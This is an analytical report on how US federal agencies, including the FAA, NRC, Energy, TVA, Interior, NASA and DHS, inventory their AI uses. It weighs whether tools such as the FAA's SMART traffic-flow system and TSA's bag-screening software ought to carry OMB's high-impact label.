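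In June the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract (Pope (2026), in *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system*). The contract covers both SMART and FMDS, a second system for managing traffic flow (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software*). The company called the work "an entire new central nervous system" for the national airspace (Pawlyk (2026), in *DOT awards AI contract for air traffic control modernization*). The FAA had launched SMART by 21 September, three months after the award (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*).

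SMART combines about 200 data streams and produces recommendations for managing the airspace and scheduling flights, according to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. Traffic managers use it. Unlike the controllers who keep aircraft apart, they look hours ahead and limit how many flights head for a crowded airport or stretch of sky, often by holding aircraft on the ground. SMART also affects airlines, and Bedford has had to say that it isn't meant to "nationalise" their schedules, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator*.

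SMART probably wasn't in the 2025 inventory as first published. The consolidated file covers a period ending on 15 November 2025, and Bedford's account in April suggests that the vendors did most of the early work after that. The department could have added SMART in a later revision, but the catalog doesn't show whether it did. The 2026 inventory is the first that should clearly include SMART, with a label.

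Some of the department's other new AI is less directly involved in aircraft operations. Peraton, the contractor that oversees the FAA's modernization program, uses AI agents to check about 1.5 million records a day, including work schedules and timelines, so that managers learn of delays early. An error could delay a radio replacement, but nobody would use the results to direct aircraft.

It is harder to tell whether AI for writing software affects safety. Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury said in July 2026 that AI had cut the department's software production time from 18 months to 18 weeks, according to Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026), but the effect on safety depends on which software he meant. Bradbury's post also makes him chair of the AI governance board, so he hears appeals over high-impact labels while publicly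 promoting faster adoption. Deputy secretaries normally combine such duties, but this arrangement doesn't make the board an independent check.

### Should SMART be marked high-impact?

Suppose SMART predicts at noon that storms will block two of the main arrival routes into Atlanta at four o'clock, and recommends accepting 60 landings an hour instead of 90. A traffic manager agrees, and the FAA holds Atlanta-bound flights on the ground in other cities. If the prediction is too pessimistic, passengers are delayed for hours unnecessarily. If SMART fails to predict storms that do occur, too many aircraft arrive at once, and controllers have to put them in holding patterns or divert them while working around the weather.

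The argument against marking it is that these are decisions about delay. Controllers still use their own radar to keep aircraft apart, and they can refuse more traffic when they have too much. Traffic managers were setting arrival limits long before SMART and can compare its advice with the weather forecast and their own experience. On this view, a bad recommendation would cause delays and extra work, and several other safeguards would have to fail before anyone was in danger. The FAA could also argue that SMART makes flying safer on balance by reducing congestion.

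That last point doesn't help much, because OMB's test is whether decisions based on the AI could significantly affect safety, and a system that prevents dangerous congestion when it works can allow it when it fails. The participant's remark about "safety critical functions" doesn't settle the matter either, because it describes what the software does, not the decisions people base on it. The number of aircraft sent toward a controller is a main factor in how hard that controller's job is.

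SMART is arguably *a* principal basis for the manager's decision, because a person can't check 200 streams of data in the few minutes available. The manager can notice that a recommendation looks odd, but will otherwise have little reason to choose 70 landings over 60. If SMART works well, managers will also get used to following it, which strengthens this argument.

The case for marking SMART's same-day recommendations as high-impact seems stronger. Its advice on schedules months ahead could reasonably go unmarked, because the FAA and the airlines have time to examine and dispute it. The cost of the extra work would be small compared with an $875 million contract, and some of the work would be useful even without the marking. For example, OMB requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly, and traffic managers ought to know how they would manage a stormy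 afternoon without SMART.

The FAA could test this judgment against records of what traffic managers do. If they accept nearly every same-day recommendation within a minute or two, it would be very hard to argue that SMART isn't a principal basis for their decisions. If they often change the numbers and can say why, the FAA would have a much better case for leaving SMART unmarked.

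## The nuclear regulator and the agencies responsible for power, dams, spacecraft and transport security

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear plants. It is not among the 41 agencies in OMB's January 2025 table, so it has no 2024 count, while the Department of Transportation has a count of zero. The NRC's list could not have contained much AI that controls anything, because the NRC doesn't run power plants the way the FAA runs the air traffic system, and the AI its staff use is mostly office software.

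### The NRC's missing list

Under M-24-10, an agency that had no AI and expected none could say so in writing instead of posting a compliance plan. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) posted a plan, so it evidently expected to have AI to report. Under the *NRC AI Compliance Plan*, last reviewed in September 2024, staff would suggest uses on an online platform, offices and IT managers would add others, and a board of senior officials would review the inventory twice a year.

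Officials would decide whether a use affected safety by comparing its type of AI, data and intended result with the purposes on OMB's list. The plan doesn't mention any use that had met this test. The agency wrote that it saw no need for waivers and did not intend to develop its own AI code. It seems to have expected to buy commercial tools and mark few, if any, as affecting safety.

Furstenau (2024), in *Advancing the Use of Artificial Intelligence at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, told the commissioners in April that the NRC had used computer vision to digitize more than 1.3 million old records and had added AI-powered search to its document system. There may be innocent reasons why neither is in OMB's table. The digitizing may have been over, and the NRC may have regarded the search tool as an ordinary commercial product that it didn't have to list. It may also have submitted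 its list late. Its status as an independent regulator doesn't explain the gap, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission are both in the table.

The plan lets the NRC leave a use out of its inventory if disclosing it could "negatively impact or create risks to the agency's mission", its employees, its customers or the public. An official could interpret that broadly enough to leave out a tool merely because it was embarrassing, though OMB doesn't accept embarrassment as a reason. There is no evidence that anyone at the NRC did so.

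Furstenau's paper is also the best source on what the staff wanted from AI. The NRC's chair asked for ideas in October 2023, and 23 offices and regions proposed 61. The agency's specialists judged that 36 suited current AI tools and that the other 25 didn't need AI. Sixteen of the 36 involved generative AI, for example to summarize documents and meeting transcripts. The other 20 involved other kinds of AI, for tasks such as analyzing public comments on proposed rules or helping to plan inspectors' schedules across regions.

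These were proposals, not working systems, and the full list is in a nonpublic attachment. Most of the published examples are clerical, except perhaps "predictive analytics", which Furstenau doesn't explain. It would affect safety if it were used to predict which plants needed an inspection, but not if it were used to predict the inspectors' workload.

The NRC's own AI is easily confused with AI in the plants it regulates. FedScoop's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommends AI framework, identifies potential use cases* originally reported that the NRC was using AI to change its approach to some nonregulated activities, but was later corrected to say that the nuclear industry was doing this. Furstenau added that the industry was also interested in using AI for regulated activities. If the NRC allowed a private plant to control its cooling pumps with AI, that would be a licensing matter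 and wouldn't add an entry to the NRC's inventory.

### Four entries for many uses

By 28 January 2026 the NRC did have a public list, on a page titled *How We Are Using AI*. It has four entries:

| Entry | Tools | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval and generation | SimplifAI, an internal chatbot | Deployed |
| Routine administrative tasks and communications | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Deployed |
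| Secure access to several language models | USAi | Pre-deployment |
| Testing of leading models | ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini for Government | Pre-deployment |

The published table doesn't show whether any of its four entries is high-impact. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version of 6 November 2026, *How We Are Using SI*, has the same entries at the same stages. The main change is that the agency replaced "AI" with "SI" in most places, following Trump's September order. One sentence now mistakenly reads "S is not used as a substitute for professional judgment". Either no project had moved to a new stage in nine months, or the agency changed the terminology without updating the entries.

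By March, the NRC already had more AI use cases than its list showed. "We have a lot of different use cases, but we rolled them up," the agency's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said in FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). She said most were still pilots and the agency was preparing to move some of them forward.

SimplifAI, a chatbot the NRC launched in August 2025, uses an OpenAI model to answer questions based on the NRC's own documents. Its inventory entry covers "licensing, oversight, and other regulatory activities", which is most of what the NRC does. Grouping uses in one entry is fine for everyday tasks such as drafting emails, which OMB lets agencies report collectively, but this entry covers much more than that.

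*FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by Scott Flanders, the NRC's chief AI officer, gives a better idea of what such an entry could cover. His examples of generative AI include reviewing applications to renew a plant's license or run a reactor at higher power, environmental reviews, and preparation for inspections. He calls the agency's uses "high-impact", but he probably means valuable, since his examples also include prioritizing emails and summarizing trip reports. The phrase isn't evidence that the NRC gave any of them OMB's label.

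An engineer reviewing a request for higher power might read earlier safety analyses of the same reactor design that the chatbot found. That use hardly needs a label. A colleague might instead ask the chatbot to summarize the application and examine only the parts that the summary flags, which would make the summary close to a principal basis for a decision about a reactor. Both uses involve the same software and fall under the same inventory entry, so officials can't label one without the other unless they list them separately. The NRC's statement that its tools don't replace professional judgment is a sensible policy, but it doesn't show how engineers use the tools in practice.

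### Power and dams

The Department of Energy listed 79 AI uses in 2024 and marked three as affecting safety or rights. OMB's table combines safety and rights in one column and doesn't name the uses, and the row-level record was not available. The three could therefore be tools for running the power grid or for screening job applicants.

Energy's totals are also a poor measure of how much AI it has. FedScoop's *Increase in Energy's reported AI uses reflects 'enhanced' guidance from White House* put the 2023 list at roughly 180 uses, four times the previous year's. The total fell to 79, then rose to 340 in 2025. The department attributed the 2023 increase to clearer guidance on what counts as research and development, and the 2025 increase may have a similar cause. FedScoop ranks Energy fourth for high-impact uses in 2025, behind Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security, so Energy probably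 marked more than three uses as high-impact that year.

One Energy tool on the 2025 list has an obvious connection to safety. The department uses Dataminr software to learn of incidents around its sites, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026), the department first deployed the tool in January 2025 and described it as working "in place of a large team". Stephen Weymouth, a professor at Georgetown University, thought the department was more likely to have bought a system it would otherwise have had to build and staff itself than to have replaced emergency staff with software.

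The entry has no information on how Energy reduces the risks. Agencies have to provide that information only for marked uses, so Energy probably didn't mark the tool, though many marked uses have similar gaps. Leaving the tool unmarked would be reasonable if the sites still report every incident to headquarters themselves and the software only alerts headquarters sooner.

The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* links to two spreadsheets, the full list and a "consolidated" one with estimated numbers of software licenses for each category of use. If the Department of Transportation uses the word in the same way, its own "consolidated" inventory covers everyday commercial AI.

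The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) marked none of its 39 AI uses in 2024 as safety-impacting. It runs reactors, dams and a grid, all of which were on OMB's list that year of purposes presumed to be safety-impacting. The more recent *TVA Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* states that TVA hasn't identified any high-impact uses, which it describes as those that "directly affect individual rights or public safety".

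OMB's definition doesn't contain the word "directly". Suppose a model predicts that a pump will last another year and an engineer postpones the repair. The model affects safety only through the engineer, so it might fall outside TVA's description, but its prediction could well be a principal basis for the engineer's decision. The difference may just be loose wording on a web page. According to the Tennessee Valley Authority's *Artificial Intelligence*, TVA does evaluate AI proposals for effects on safety or rights, and its chief AI officer oversees AI with a risk council.

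TVA's zero is credible for AI that controls reactors, because the NRC regulates TVA's reactors and would examine any such use closely. The zero is less convincing for maintenance and forecasting, where an engineer could come to depend on a model without anyone deciding to put it in control. TVA's row-level record, which would show whether it has such tools, was also unavailable.

The Department of the Interior also marked none of its 180 uses in 2024. Its Bureau of Reclamation runs dams across the western states, and the department's undated *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* describes several of the bureau's forecasting projects. That list has no impact labels, and because it is older, some of these projects may not be among the 180.

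The project closest to dam safety forecasts river flow over the next ten days. For a year, Reclamation and partners including TVA compared existing forecasting products by checking their daily forecasts against measured flow. A private company's machine-learning product did best overall. Several entrants in a companion prize competition also beat forecasts from NOAA, the government's weather agency. Reclamation was still evaluating the best of them, and the list gives the stage as "not in production".

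A dam operator who expects a flood can release water early to make room for it. If the forecast is too low, the operator keeps the reservoir full and may have to release a lot of water at once when the flood arrives, which could endanger people downstream. There would therefore be a strong case for applying the label to a ten-day forecast that operators relied on, but a forecast still under evaluation doesn't need it.

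Reclamation's PyForecast software was further along, at the "implementation" stage. Its water supply predictions matter mainly for how much water farms and cities will get, so a mistake is much less likely to hurt anyone quickly. Two other projects, on snow cover and on weather two to six weeks ahead, were still in development. On this evidence, Interior had good reasons not to mark its dam-related tools, at least until operators started using the river forecasts.

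### NASA's explanation

NASA listed 425 AI uses for 2025 and labeled almost none of them high-impact. Spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop in 2026 that NASA had at first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, "but after thorough assessment they did not meet the criteria". NASA now has one use with the label. FedScoop doesn't name any of the four or describe what the labeled use does, so it isn't clear whether it got the label because it could affect the safety of astronauts, the safety of people on the ground or someone's rights.

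Dooren's main explanation was that safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict that most of NASA's AI is still in research or discovery, not in operation. This is plausible, given how much research is on the list. She also said NASA had completed an impact assessment for every use, which is more than OMB requires. If the assessments were serious, NASA has better grounds for its low number than an agency that assessed only the uses its staff had flagged.

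Still, dozens of the 425 uses could be in operation even if "most" are not. Strict standards for human spaceflight also have little bearing on AI in uncrewed spacecraft. Software that steers a rover on Mars would have fit OMB's 2024 list of presumed purposes. But the rover can't injure anyone there, so under the 2025 rules NASA could leave the software unmarked without arguing that it is still research.

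### Airport screening, the Coast Guard and infrastructure protection

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) marked 34 of its 183 uses in OMB's January 2025 table, far more than the other agencies here. In December 2024, its chief AI officer counted 39 marked uses among 158 active ones (Hysen (2024), in *AI at DHS*), and the reason for the difference isn't clear. Most of the marked uses he describes involve face recognition, immigration or the border.

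In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (2025) listed 19 AI uses at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, two at the Coast Guard, and 15 at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect systems such as power and water from attack. Records of the individual uses at these three agencies were not available, so it is unclear whether any of the 36 were marked for safety.

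The closest to a confirmed case is software that spots suspected contraband in suitcases, which New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) includes among the department's safety-impacting uses. New America doesn't say which agency runs the software. It could be TSA, but Customs and Border Protection also searches luggage, and "contraband" sounds more like customs work.

Customs and Border Protection uses a scanner to find weapons and other hidden objects on pedestrians. Hysen lists it among the marked uses, though he doesn't say whether it was marked for safety or rights. TSA has been developing AI-enhanced body scanners for airports. The two do much the same job, so it would be odd if DHS marked one and not the other.

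Hysen also explains how he decided individual cases, which the other agencies here mostly haven't done. He removed the presumption from 27 uses. One was a set of border surveillance towers that use AI to detect people, with agents reviewing every alert before acting. He still told the border agency to apply the safeguards to the towers, and he wrote that he would change his mind if alerts sent agents out automatically.

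But he marked a score that predicts whether migrants released from detention will comply with monitoring, because it was one of many factors that inform officers' decisions. That is a broad reading of "principal basis". If the FAA applied the same reading to storm displays or SMART, it would struggle to argue that they only give advice.

DHS was also more open about sensitive uses. Hysen reported that the department had reviewed those it previously kept secret and could disclose at least something about every use that M-24-10 covered. This weakens the case for the NRC and the Department of Transportation allowing themselves to leave whole entries off their lists. If DHS can publish a line about a border surveillance tool, they can probably do the same for most of their own sensitive uses.

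The Department of Homeland Security's archived *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, an earlier list without impact labels, describes two relevant CISA projects, both just starting at the time. One searches for anomalies in data from critical infrastructure networks, including industrial control systems, so that analysts can look for intruders. The other recommends courses of action to duty officers in CISA's operations center, based on how an incident could affect essential services. The second seems to warrant an impact label more than the first, because an officer in a hurry may simply follow the recommendation. The Coast Guard's two uses remain unidentified.

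ICAO's *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026) describes TSA's tools more fully, but without labels. In it, the United States explains the tools to other countries' aviation authorities. Some have little to do with safety decisions, such as a chatbot that looks up procedures for officers and software that helps decide how many lanes to open. Others search carry-on bags for prohibited items using deep learning or three-dimensional X-ray images. A government laboratory is helping to check that the algorithms respond to actual threats and not to irrelevant details in the images.

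TSA says that it keeps human oversight for complex or ambiguous situations, and that automated detection lets officers "focus on alarmed bags". An officer opens any bag that sets off an alarm and can correct a mistake, but may hardly look at a bag that doesn't, in which case the software has in effect cleared it for the aircraft. Hysen's argument about the border towers, that a person reviews every alert, therefore covers only the bags that set off an alarm. If an officer still examines the image of every bag, TSA could reasonably call the software an aid. If officers look only at the bags that set off an alarm, the software is a principal basis for clearing all the others, and TSA should mark it as high-impact.
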